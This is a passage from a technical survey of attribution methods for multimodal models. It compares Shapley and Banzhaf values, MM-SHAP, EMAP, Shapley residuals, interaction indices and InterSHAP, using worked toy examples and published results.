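As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, Shapley values average an input's contribution over orders, and Banzhaf values average it over sets of the other inputs. The weights coincide for two inputs, so all four toy models keep their scores, but they differ for three. Suppose that to answer a question about a video, a model needs the pictures, the soundtrack and the question. Each input changes the output only if the other two are already there. That holds for one of the four possible sets of other inputs, so each Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the total is 0.75. Each input comes last in a third of the orders, so each Shapley value is 1/3 and the total is 1. With ten such inputs, the Banzhaf total falls to about 0.02.

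*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such measures for explaining AI, confirms that Banzhaf values satisfy every classical axiom except efficiency. They instead satisfy what *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) calls 2-efficiency, which means that if two inputs merge into one, the merged input gets the sum of their scores. Merging the pictures and soundtrack into a single "video" input turns the model into a two-input AND, where the video's Banzhaf value is 1/2, the sum of the two separate values of 1/4. The video's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values summed to 2/3. Researchers therefore have to choose between scores that always sum to the model's total and scores that still add up when two inputs merge. This choice matters in practice for multimodal models because researchers decide how finely to divide an image.

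The case for dropping efficiency depends partly on what the scores are meant to represent. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* points out that people splitting a cost need shares that add up to the bill, while people measuring voting power don't need the powers to sum to any particular total. Dropping efficiency can also make scores more stable. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives how much the scores can change when the value function changes, for instance because of a new baseline. For ten inputs, its formulas give a worst-case factor of 0.06 for Banzhaf values, 0.45 for Shapley values and 3.3 for removing one input at a time. Shapley values are the most stable among rules that keep efficiency and a mild bound on the scores. For tree-based models, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that Banzhaf values are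 convenient to compute and often rank features much as Shapley values do.

When attributions sum to the whole, each one can be read as a share of it. A model in use normally receives all its inputs, and Shapley values divide their joint effect among them in the units of the output. If the probability of "yes" rose by 0.6 and a patch scored 0.3, the patch is credited with half of the rise. Banzhaf values need not sum to the change in output, so a total of 0.02 could mean that the output barely changed, or that it changed a lot but only when every input was present. A reader needs to distinguish these cases to compare how much an X-ray mattered for two patients, but not to rank the patches of one X-ray.

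### Objections to Shapley values, and some replies

Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values can divide credit differently even when the information stays the same. If the data include an exact copy of one feature, a model that reads the copy and a model that ignores it can give identical outputs on every real example but have different Shapley values. Suppose a user sends a photograph and a typed question, and the model needs both. Each gets 1/2 of the credit. Now the user adds a recording of the same question, and the model can work from either version. The scores still sum to 1, but the photograph gets 2/3 and each version of the question gets 1/6, so the question's total credit drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

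One fix, proposed by Frye, Feige and Rowat, keeps the requirement that attributions sum to the whole but drops symmetry. It averages only over feature orders that put causes before their effects, so a feature copied from another gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues respond that the scores then depend heavily on prior beliefs about causes.

Their next example has the same arithmetic. A beetle grows long wings only at a certain temperature, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. Shapley values give the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. Kumar and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton for the view that people prefer necessary causes, which here means the temperature, and conclude that splitting the outcome additively is a mistake. The example is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the temperature still gets four times as much credit as either mutation. The remaining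 dispute is whether a mutation deserves any credit when the other could replace it.

Requiring attributions to sum to the whole can produce misleading scores even when a model has only one input. For example, a model computes 2 − (x − 1)², and its average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the input's score must also be 2. The person may conclude from this large positive score that raising x would help, but 2 is the maximum output, and any change to x lowers it. The score explains why the output is above average, but people who want to know what to change need a different explanation.

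Later work, such as *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, cites Kumar and colleagues against efficiency in particular, but the section on "additivity" in Kumar and colleagues' paper is mostly about the linearity axiom. The statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) criticize efficiency directly in *Feature Importance*. They see no reason why importance should add up when features interact. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and prefer to leave out one feature and measure the increase in prediction error. That increase is easy to interpret, but it has the same weakness as the OR row in the table above, because two perfectly correlated features both score zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that a user could wrongly conclude that neither matters. They study importance in a whole population, but the same trade-off applies to a single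 output.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a broader objection by constructing functions for which exact Shapley values give credit to irrelevant features and zero to relevant ones. In this line of work, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that relevance and attribution are simply different measures, because early advocates of Shapley values said that a feature with no influence would get zero. But a feature with influence can also get zero, if it raises the output when added to some sets of features and lowers it when added to others. And a feature that isn't needed to guarantee the prediction may still change the output when other inputs are missing. The constructions are therefore a good reason not to read Shapley values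 as a list of what guaranteed an answer, but they don't show that the values misreport average changes in the output, which is all they are defined to measure.

### Shares per modality

The sum condition also makes it possible to add up scores by modality, since they share a common total. Parcalabescu and Frank used this idea to build MM-SHAP, which measures how much a model relies on text and how much on images. Earlier studies had measured lost accuracy and disagreed about which modality mattered more. Accuracy can also fail to show that a model relies on a modality. For example, a model may correctly answer that a picture of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat. If it still answers "no match" after the image is deleted, accuracy stays the same and the image appears unimportant, even though the model may have compared it with the caption.

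MM-SHAP treats each text token and image patch as an input and estimates its Shapley value φ_j for the model's output. It then adds the absolute values within each modality and converts them to shares:

text share = Σ_text |φ_j| / (Σ_text |φ_j| + Σ_image |φ_j|).

On matching photographs and captions from the MSCOCO dataset, the text share was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and 63.4% for a version of ALBEF trained for image retrieval. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that models can lean towards either modality. LXMERT's text share rose to 62.8% when the captions didn't match the photographs, so which modality a model leans towards also depends on the example.

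Adding the scores was justified because they sum to the joint gain, but their absolute values generally do not. Suppose two words score +0.6 and −0.2, and two patches score +0.5 and −0.1. The signed scores give each modality 0.4 and sum to the joint gain of 0.8. The absolute values give text 0.8 and the image 0.6, which total 1.4, so text's share is 57%. Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute values because a word that lowers the output is still a word the model used. The resulting scores measure each modality's activity but no longer divide the output between them. Dividing each modality's score by the total makes the shares add up to 100% for any model, as in Amit and colleagues' score. It also removes the size of the effect, so a model whose output moved by 0.01 can get the same shares as one whose output moved by 0.9.

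The text share also depends on how many pieces each input is split into. If a model needs every one of m patches and n words, each gets 1/(m + n) of the credit, and the text share is n/(m + n). With 16 words, that share is 50% for 16 patches and 8% for 196. Parcalabescu and Frank sensibly match the number of patches to the length of the text, but a share near 50%, like CLIP's, could then come either from the text and image contributing separately and equally or from a model that needs every patch and word.

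### Text shares in models that write answers

In 2025 Parcalabescu and Frank extended the method to models that generate text, in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*. Each input has one Shapley value for each output token. They divide each value by the sum of absolute values for that output token and average the signed ratios over the output. Then they take absolute values and add them by modality. They tested four models with 7 billion parameters on 100 examples per dataset. In the MSCOCO task, the model chose between a correct caption and one that didn't fit the image, shown in random order.

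| Model | VQA accuracy | Text share, VQA answer | Text share, VQA explanation | MSCOCO accuracy | Text share, MSCOCO answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 99% | 88% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

The explanation column covers explanations the model wrote after answering. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these models rely heavily on text, but that they rely more on the image when explaining an answer than when giving it.

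In the MSCOCO columns, a small image share doesn't show that the image made little difference to which answer the model chose. If the wrong caption is an ordinary caption for some other photograph, as in the 2022 experiments, the text gives almost no clue to which one is right. A model that is right every time must be using the picture, yet LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's image share is 4%. A likely reason is that the total being divided covers the whole change from a fully masked input to the finished answer, and much of the rise in the probability of "A" or "B" presumably comes from the instruction to choose between them. A baseline that kept the instruction would leave a different total.

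Averaging contributions over output tokens before taking the absolute value also affects the comparison between answers and explanations. A word's positive contribution to one token and negative contribution to another can cancel out. Explanations are longer than answers and give more chances for this, so cancellation may explain part of the fall in the text share.

### An occlusion score for medical models

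In *What are You Looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) calculate each modality's share without Shapley values. They mask one part of the input at a time, add up the absolute changes in the output for each modality, average over the dataset and divide by the total. In the AND model, removing one modality at a time gives scores of 1 and 1, which become shares of 0.5 and 0.5. This hides the double counting. In the OR model, both scores are 0, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero. Both shares are therefore 0, although Gapp and colleagues state that the shares always sum to 1.

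They applied the score to networks that classify diseases from a chest X-ray and its report, eye diseases from a retinal photograph and patient data, and the course of head and neck cancer from a CT scan and patient data. Some networks relied almost entirely on one modality. One design, which combined a vision transformer with a small network for the other data, had an image share of 0.02 on the X-rays and 0.00 on the CT scans, but 0.67 on the retinal photographs.

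The results depend on the size of the mask. For one X-ray network, Gapp and colleagues report an image share of 0.59 when they mask the image in 196 patches and the report word by word. When they divide both into 16 parts, the image share is 0.24. They recommend the second setting for this network and say that fine masks tend to overstate the image's contribution, so their main figure of 0.59 is doubtful. The shares sum to 1 at either setting, so checking the sum would not reveal that the main modality has changed from image to text.

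## What one score per input cannot show

One can find out what attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 leave out by treating them as a small model of v and checking how well it predicts. The prediction for a set S is a constant c plus a weight for each input in the set:

v̂(S) = c + Σ w_i, summed over the inputs i in S.

With one image and one text, v has four values, but v̂ has only three adjustable numbers: c, w_image and w_text. So there are value functions that no choice of weights can match.

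### The best additive fit

Baniecki and colleagues measure how faithful an explanation of CLIP is by its squared error over all masks. For two modalities, a short calculation gives the best additive fit under this measure. In an additive model the joint gain equals the sum of the separate gains, so v̂(both) − v̂(image) − v̂(text) + v̂(none) = 0. Let I be the same combination of the true values, in other words the joint gain minus the separate gains. The four errors e = v − v̂ must then satisfy

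e(both) − e(image) − e(text) + e(none) = I.

The sum of the squared errors is smallest when I is divided equally among them, so every error has size |I|/4. Each weight is then the input's Shapley value.

| Model | True v (none, image, text, both) | c | Weights | Fitted values | Error at each mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25 |
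| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Text-only | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

For AND, the fit is too high when only one input is present and too low when both or neither are. For OR, the errors are reversed. Both fits have the same weights, so a heatmap, which shows only weights, cannot distinguish the two models.

Requiring the scores to account for the whole joint gain makes the fit worse. Suppose v̂ has to be exact for the empty and the full input. The weights for AND stay at 0.5, but c rises to 0 and the predictions become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The error is 0.5 for each input with only one modality, and the total squared error doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The requirement may be reasonable for explaining the actual output, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants to know what the model would do without the X-ray.

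AND and OR also get identical weights only when all masks count equally. Baniecki and colleagues let the user choose p, the probability that a mask keeps each input. All masks count equally at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, nearly complete inputs count most, and the best weights are 0.9 each for AND and 0.1 each for OR. These sum to 1.8 and 0.2, although the joint gain is 1 in both models. In general, the sum differs from the joint gain by (2p − 1)·I, so this gap measures the interaction.

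The best additive fit to an AND gets worse as the number of inputs grows. With d inputs and equal mask weights, it explains d/(2^d − 1) of the variance in v, which is 67% for two inputs, 43% for three and 1% for ten.

### Shapley residuals

The team behind the 2020 objections to Shapley values later proposed a way to measure this loss for each input. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), draw every set of inputs as a corner and connect two corners when they differ by one input. For an image and a text this gives a square, with the change in v written on each of its four edges. The residual for the image then takes three steps:

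1. Keep the changes on the two edges that add the image, and write zero on the two that add the text.
2. Find the value function v_image, starting from 0 at the empty set, whose changes along the four edges come closest to these numbers in squared error. Its value for the full set is the image's Shapley value.
3. Subtract the changes in v_image from the numbers in step 1. What remains on the edges is the Shapley residual.

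If the image adds the same amount with and without the text, the residual is zero. In the AND model, the image adds 0 alone and 1 after the text. The closest v_image has the values 0, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.5 for none, image, text and both, which leaves a residual of 0.25 or −0.25 on each of the four edges. The OR model's residual has the opposite sign on every edge. The length of the residual, the square root of its summed squares, is 0.5 for both models.

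For two inputs, that length is always |I|/2, so it gives the size of I but not its sign. Kumar and colleagues use a scaled version of the length in their experiments. It can show that a score hides an interaction, but not whether the interaction is synergy or redundancy.

With more inputs, residuals can show which inputs interact. Take the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent and each has mean zero. At the point (1, 1, 1), both functions equal 3 and every Shapley value is 1. All residuals are zero for the first function. For the second, the residual is zero for x₁, nonzero for x₂ and x₃, and zero for the pair {x₂, x₃}, so x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other. If the residual for the set of all image patches were zero, v would be the sum of an image part and a text part.

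An input can decide the outcome and still have a Shapley value of zero, because its positive and negative effects cancel. Kumar and colleagues imagine an admissions model that uses only gender and department, and rejects a woman whom it would have admitted if she were a man. Each feature adds 1 to her score when the other is unknown and subtracts 1 when the other is known, so both Shapley values are 0. They also found partial cancellation in a decision tree trained on real data to predict whether an office is occupied. For one light level at one hour, the light reading raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.04, which makes light look unimportant.

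The meaning of a residual depends on how one fills in missing inputs. If the missing values are inferred from the known inputs, a purely additive model can have non-zero residuals because its inputs are correlated. Captions and photographs usually are correlated, so a residual computed this way may reflect the data rather than the model. Residuals are also hard to compute exactly, because the calculation needs v for every set of inputs. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 inputs, which is enough for whole modalities but far too few for the 226 patches and words of a CLIP input.

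### An impossibility theorem about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result that sounds fatal for attributions that sum to the whole. They consider someone who sees a feature's attribution and wants to infer how the output would respond to a small change in that feature, for instance whether it would rise or fall. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

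- The attributions are complete, with the average output over a set of baseline inputs as the starting point.
- They are also linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some baseline values lie outside the small neighbourhood of interest.
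- The possible models include functions that behave in any of the ways under consideration near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the attributions can distinguish two local behaviours better than random guessing in the worst case. The rule's lowest rate of correct answers over all models with the first behaviour, plus its lowest rate over all models with the second, is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

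A model with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(x) minus the average output. Suppose the output is 1 at x and rises slightly as x grows. The score is 0 if the function's values far from x bring the average to 1, and 1 if they bring it to 0, even though the function behaves the same way near x in both cases. Choosing the values far from x can also give a rising and a falling function the same score.

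The theorem holds even with one feature, so it does not depend on interactions, and adding interaction terms to an explanation would not avoid it. Like the earlier example of 2 − (x − 1)², it counts against using a score to predict what happens when an input changes, but not against using it to explain why the output differs from the average. Bilodeau and colleagues give a real example of such a prediction, from a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

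Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained networks, since a worst-case theorem does not establish that they fail there. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP (a widely used estimate of Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on the image datasets. The image features were single pixels, which rarely matter individually, so we can infer little from these results about patches or whole modalities.

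Removing a modality is a large change, but attributions can't be relied on to predict its effect either, since AND and OR get equal scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model on altered inputs. For small changes to ten features, they estimate that a reliable test takes about 20,000 runs, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. For two modalities, four runs give every value of v.

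### Errors over every possible removal

*Sum-of-Parts*, by You, Qu and colleagues (2023), contains a second theoretical result, which concerns interactions. They ask how well one score per feature can predict the effect of every possible deletion and insertion. The deletion error of a subset is the gap between the drop in output from removing it and the sum of its scores. The insertion error is the corresponding gap for adding it to an empty input. They add up these errors over all 2^d subsets of d features.

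In the two-input AND model, removing the image, the text or both always causes a drop of 1. No pair of scores can predict all three drops exactly, because each score would have to be 1 and so would their sum. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 achieve the smallest possible total error, which is 1, and so do scores of 1 and 1. By this measure, scores that sum to the joint gain are no better than scores that sum to twice as much.

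You and colleagues used a linear program to find the best scores for ANDs of 2 to 20 features. The smallest total error grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. They prove that the program gives a lower bound on the error for each number of features, but the exponential growth is a conjecture based on a fitted curve. The total grows because the number of subsets also grows exponentially, while the average error per subset falls. That average is 0.25 for two features and, on their curve, about 0.18 for 20.

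Insertion errors are even less informative for AND. An explanation that gives every feature a score of zero has a total insertion error of only 1, because it is wrong about only the full set. You et al. therefore analyse a sum of two ANDs that share some features. On their fitted curve, the smallest total error for 18 features is about 140, spread over 262,144 subsets. The average error can be this small even when the prediction for the full input, the only case a user sees, is badly wrong.

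You et al. attribute the problem to correlated features, but their proofs concern features that the function multiplies together, and don't use the data distribution. If a model adds two strongly correlated features, one score per feature exactly predicts the effect of every insertion and deletion. The proofs also don't cover trained multimodal models.

They also show that one score for the whole group of features in an AND predicts every insertion and deletion without error, and that a polynomial with m product terms needs at most m groups. OR, which equals a + b − ab when a and b are 0 or 1, needs scores of 1 for the image, 1 for the text and −1 for the pair. You et al. used this idea to build networks that predict from a weighted sum of learned feature groups, and tested them on photographs, maps of matter in the universe and text, one modality at a time.

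### Projecting a model onto an additive one

Researchers can also test for additivity across a dataset, using real inputs instead of masks. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) examined whether multimodal classifiers owed their accuracy to interactions between image and text. Researchers often inferred that they did when a complex model beat a simple one. Hessel and Lee instead removed the interactions from the complex model and checked whether it got worse.

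Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), starts by running the model on every pairing of the N texts and N images in a test set, including the mismatched ones. The additive prediction for text i with image i is then

(average output for text i over all images) + (average output for image i over all texts) − (average output over all pairs).

Hessel and Lee prove that, of all functions that add a text score to an image score, this is the unique closest to the original model in squared error over all N² pairs. Each score may still be a complicated function of its own modality. The last step is to compare the accuracy of the original and projected models on the N real pairs.

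Take a model that computes XOR or AND from one text digit and one image digit, with all four combinations in the test set:

| Text | Image | XOR output | XOR projected | AND output | AND projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

For XOR, the average output is 0.5 for each text, for each image and overall, so every projected value is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives no information about the answer. For AND, the projection gives the same four numbers as the best additive fit over masks. Each is off by 0.25, but a cut-off at 0.5 still classifies every case correctly. The same is true of OR. Hessel and Lee note that additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible rules for two binary inputs, all except XOR and its opposite, but for AND and OR this holds only after applying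 a cut-off. A drop in accuracy under EMAP is therefore evidence that the model used interactions to get answers right, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule out interactions, since AND, the plainest case of synergy, produces no drop.

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on tasks that require interaction. On artificial data where the label depended on the product of two vectors, EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. It reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another set of questions about photographs. The drop on VQA 2.0 fits the later estimate by Liang and colleagues that synergy makes up most of the joint information in that dataset. The projected models still scored higher than always giving the most common answer (23.4% on VQA 2.0 and 18.1% on GQA), so some of LXMERT's accuracy came from the separate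 inputs.

They then turned to seven tasks built from social media posts, which nobody had balanced to require both modalities. They compared a linear model with three that can represent interactions: a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, a small neural network and LXMERT. The table gives the best of the three for each task, with scores out of 100 on that task's metric.

| Task | Linear model | Best interactive model | After EMAP |
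|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, the author's intent | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram, how the meanings of image and text relate | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram, how literally image and text overlap | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter, what the image adds to the text | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit, which post is more popular | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter sentiment, small dataset | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
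| Twitter sentiment, larger dataset | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

In the last row, the interactive model beat the linear one by almost five points and kept nearly all of that lead without cross-modal interactions. The lead must therefore come from better use of each modality separately, though many researchers would have credited it to combining image and text. Removing the interactions caused a clear loss only on the task about what an image adds to a tweet. For that task, EMAP also identified individual posts where the interaction changed the model's answer, such as a photograph whose caption mentions a dog with eyebrows, which may be hard to spot without the caption. On the other six tasks, the original and projected models gave the same label more than 95% of the time.

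Hessel and Lee don't conclude that interactions are unimportant. Additive models can represent very few logical rules once there are more variables. With three binary features per modality, they perfectly fitted none of over five million randomly generated rules. Hessel and Lee suggest that the social media tasks may not need reasoning across modalities, that the models may have had too little data to learn it, or that they processed each modality too weakly to support it. The findings come from 2020 models and are little evidence of what larger vision-language models would do on the same posts.

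One limit of EMAP is that the projection depends on how the model behaves on mismatched text-image pairs, most of which would never occur in use. The projection is also the closest additive function to the model, which need not be the most accurate additive classifier for the task. A drop in performance from the model to its projection therefore tells us about how this model works, but a different additive model might still do as well as the original. EMAP also requires running the model on all N² pairings of N texts and N images. For large test sets, Hessel and Lee suggest repeated random samples of about 500 examples, which still means 250,000 pairings per sample.

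### Where single scores are enough

A single score per input can still describe a decision well when the inputs hardly interact, and one can measure whether they do. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with the image, 0.60 with the text and 0.85 with both. The joint gain is 0.75 and the separate gains are 0.20 and 0.50, so the interaction I is 0.05. The best additive fit is off by about 0.01 at each mask. The Shapley values are 0.225 for the image and 0.525 for the text. Removing the image when both inputs are present lowers the probability by 0.25, so the image's score is a good guide to the effect of removing it.

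For two inputs, the gap between a Shapley value and the loss from removing that input is always |I|/2. If |I|/2 is small compared with the scores, the scores can be reported without I. Here |I|/2 is 0.025 and the scores are 0.225. In the AND and OR models, |I|/2 is 0.5, as large as the scores, so reporting them without I would mislead readers.

Baniecki and colleagues write the squared error as an average over random masks, so it can be estimated from a sample of masks even when the input has hundreds of patches and words. One fits the weights on some masks and measures the error on others. However, a low average error does not guarantee an accurate prediction for the full input. For an AND of ten inputs, the average squared error is about 0.001 because the output is nearly always zero, yet the fit predicts 0.01 for the full input when the true value is 1. The average error should therefore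 be compared with how much v varies, and the error on the full input should be checked separately.

A small I between whole modalities justifies one score per modality, but not one score per patch or word. Synergy between some patches and words can cancel redundancy between others, and patches can interact with each other. I may also be small only for the chosen baseline and output scale. For example, the same model can have zero I in log-odds and nonzero I in probabilities.

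EMAP can check a claim about a whole dataset if one compares output values as well as accuracy. Accuracy alone would not reveal the interaction in an AND model, but the differences of 0.25 between its original and projected outputs would.

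## Adding interaction terms to the sum

Giving each input a single score causes errors for AND and OR, but these disappear if the explanation can also give a score to the pair. The argument for attributions that sum to the whole had a contentious third premise, that all the credit can be divided among single inputs. Without this premise, the scores can still sum to the whole change from the baseline, but some of them belong to groups of inputs.

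### Harsanyi dividends

The natural score for the pair is the joint gain minus the separate gains, v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none). Game theorists call this the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi. The dividend of a single input is its gain alone, such as v(image) − v(none) for the image.

| Model | Dividend of image | Dividend of text | Dividend of the pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
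| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Text-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value v of any set of inputs equals v(none) plus the dividends of every group whose members are all in the set. In the OR model, the image alone gives 0 + 1 = 1, and both inputs give 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The four models now have four different explanations, and each still sums to the joint gain. So an explanation can meet the sum condition without dividing synergy between the image and the text.

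Shapley values split each dividend equally among the members of its group, which makes AND and OR look alike.

The loss from removing the image is the image's own dividend plus the dividend of every group it belongs to. In the OR model, this loss is 1 − 1 = 0, even though the image's own dividend is 1.

For any group S, the formula is

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all sets T contained in S.

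With n inputs there are 2^n − 1 dividends, which means 3 for two modalities and 7 for three, but far too many to compute for hundreds of patches and words. Methods that work on patches and words therefore usually include terms only for single inputs and pairs, and they need a rule for handling effects that depend on three or more inputs together.

### Four ways to stop at pairs

All four of the main indices average the same quantity over different backgrounds. For inputs i and j and a set T of other inputs already present, let

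Δ_ij(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

If T is empty, this is the dividend of the pair.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, gives the pair

Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δ_ij(T).

The Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to every size of background, meaning the set of other inputs present. For a single input, it reduces to the Shapley value. The Shapley values already sum to the joint gain, so adding the pair scores counts some effects twice and breaks the sum condition.

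*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) keeps the sum. A single input gets only its own dividend, and a pair gets

(2/n) · Σ_T Δ_ij(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Singles and pairs together sum to v(all) − v(none). The cost is that each single score comes from one comparison, between the fully masked input and the same input with one patch or word restored, which is about as far from normal data as a masked input can get. A *Technical Note* (2020) on such indices spells out a related property, called interaction distribution: when an effect needs more than two inputs, all of it goes to the pairs and none to the singles.

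*Faith-Shap* (2022) treats the scores as a prediction of v, made by adding the scores of the singles and pairs that are present. It minimizes the squared error over all sets S, with weights proportional to

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

and requires the prediction to be exact for the empty and the full input. The scores therefore sum to the joint gain. *Faith-Shap* proves that this is the only index fitted in this way that satisfies pairwise versions of the four Shapley axioms. It doesn't have the interaction distribution property, so singles can receive part of an effect that needs many inputs, and even with the opposite sign.

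The last of the four is the weighted Banzhaf interaction index, from *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010). It supposes that each other input is present with probability p:

Σ_T p^|T| (1 − p)^(n − |T| − 2) · Δ_ij(T).

This is also the pair's coefficient in the best fit using single inputs and pairs, when masks keep each input with probability p. Averaging the index over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley interaction index. It does not satisfy the sum condition, because the fit need not be exact at the full or the empty input.

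A three-input AND shows how much these choices matter. Suppose again that a model can answer a question about a video only if it has the pictures, the soundtrack and the question. The dividends of the single inputs and the pairs are all zero, and the dividend of the whole group is 1. An explanation that stops at pairs has to assign that 1 to single inputs or pairs, or leave it out. The last column of the table gives the mean squared error, over the eight possible masks, of predicting v by adding up the scores.

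| Index | Each single | Each pair | Sum of all scores | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.833 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.042 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Banzhaf fit, p = 0.5 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.016 |

(The Banzhaf fit also includes a constant of 0.125. The Shapley interaction index was never meant as a prediction, so its large error is no surprise.)

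The Banzhaf fit is the most accurate, but its scores have the wrong sum. Of the two indices with the right sum, Faith-Shap has half the error of the other, but its scores for single inputs are less intuitive. Both Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf fit give every input a negative score, although no input ever lowers the output. This would mislead readers who take a negative score as evidence against the answer.

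### InterSHAP: what share of the output is interaction

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, avoid most of this difficulty by treating each modality as one input. Their score, InterSHAP, is the percentage of a model's behaviour that comes from interactions between modalities. It takes five steps:

1. Run the model on every combination of kept and masked modalities. For two modalities this is four runs per example.
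2. Compute the Shapley interaction index for each pair, and enter half of it under each member of the pair.
3. Subtract those halves from each modality's Shapley value. The remainder is the modality's own effect.
4. Average each entry over the dataset and take its absolute value.
5. Divide the sum of the interaction entries by the sum of all entries.

The halving in the second step corrects the Shapley interaction index so that its entries sum to the joint gain, until the fourth step discards their signs. With two modalities, these entries are the Harsanyi dividends. For a single example, the score is therefore the absolute value of the pair's dividend divided by the sum of the absolute values of all three dividends. The score is 100% for the AND model and 0% for the Additive and Text-only models. It is 33% for the OR model, whose dividends are 1, 1 and −1.

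To test the score, Wenderoth and colleagues generated datasets of 20,000 examples from an XOR rule, with about 100 features per modality. In one dataset, a single modality contained all the information. In another, the information was present only in the combination of modalities. A third repeated the information in both modalities, and a fourth was random. They scored a small neural network trained on each dataset and, where possible, the XOR rule itself.

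| Dataset | XOR rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| All information in one modality | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Information only in the combination | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Same information in both modalities | – | 38.6% |
| Random | – | 57.8% |

The first two rows are a clear success. The other two have no known right answer, as Wenderoth and colleagues acknowledge, but they matter for how people use the score. The 38.6% on repeated information is close to the OR model's 33%, so it could be largely redundancy. On random data the network could only guess, yet InterSHAP attributed more than half of its behaviour to interaction. Wenderoth and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the score can detect interactions whether or not they improve accuracy. EMAP, which removes interactions and measures the change in accuracy, found almost no interaction in the same network. A high InterSHAP score alone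 is therefore no evidence that a model combines its inputs usefully.

Averaging before taking absolute values can hide interactions. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order so that opposing effects cancel and noise doesn't inflate the score. But if a model behaves like AND on half its examples and like OR on the other half, the interactions of +1 and −1 cancel and the score is 0%. A local version that takes absolute values first would give an average of 67%. In a study of 7,132 blood-forming cells, described by their RNA and proteins, the overall score was at most 1.9%. Yet for the rarest type, with 97 cells, interactions accounted for about 0.45 of the 0.52 by which the average predicted probability exceeded its baseline.

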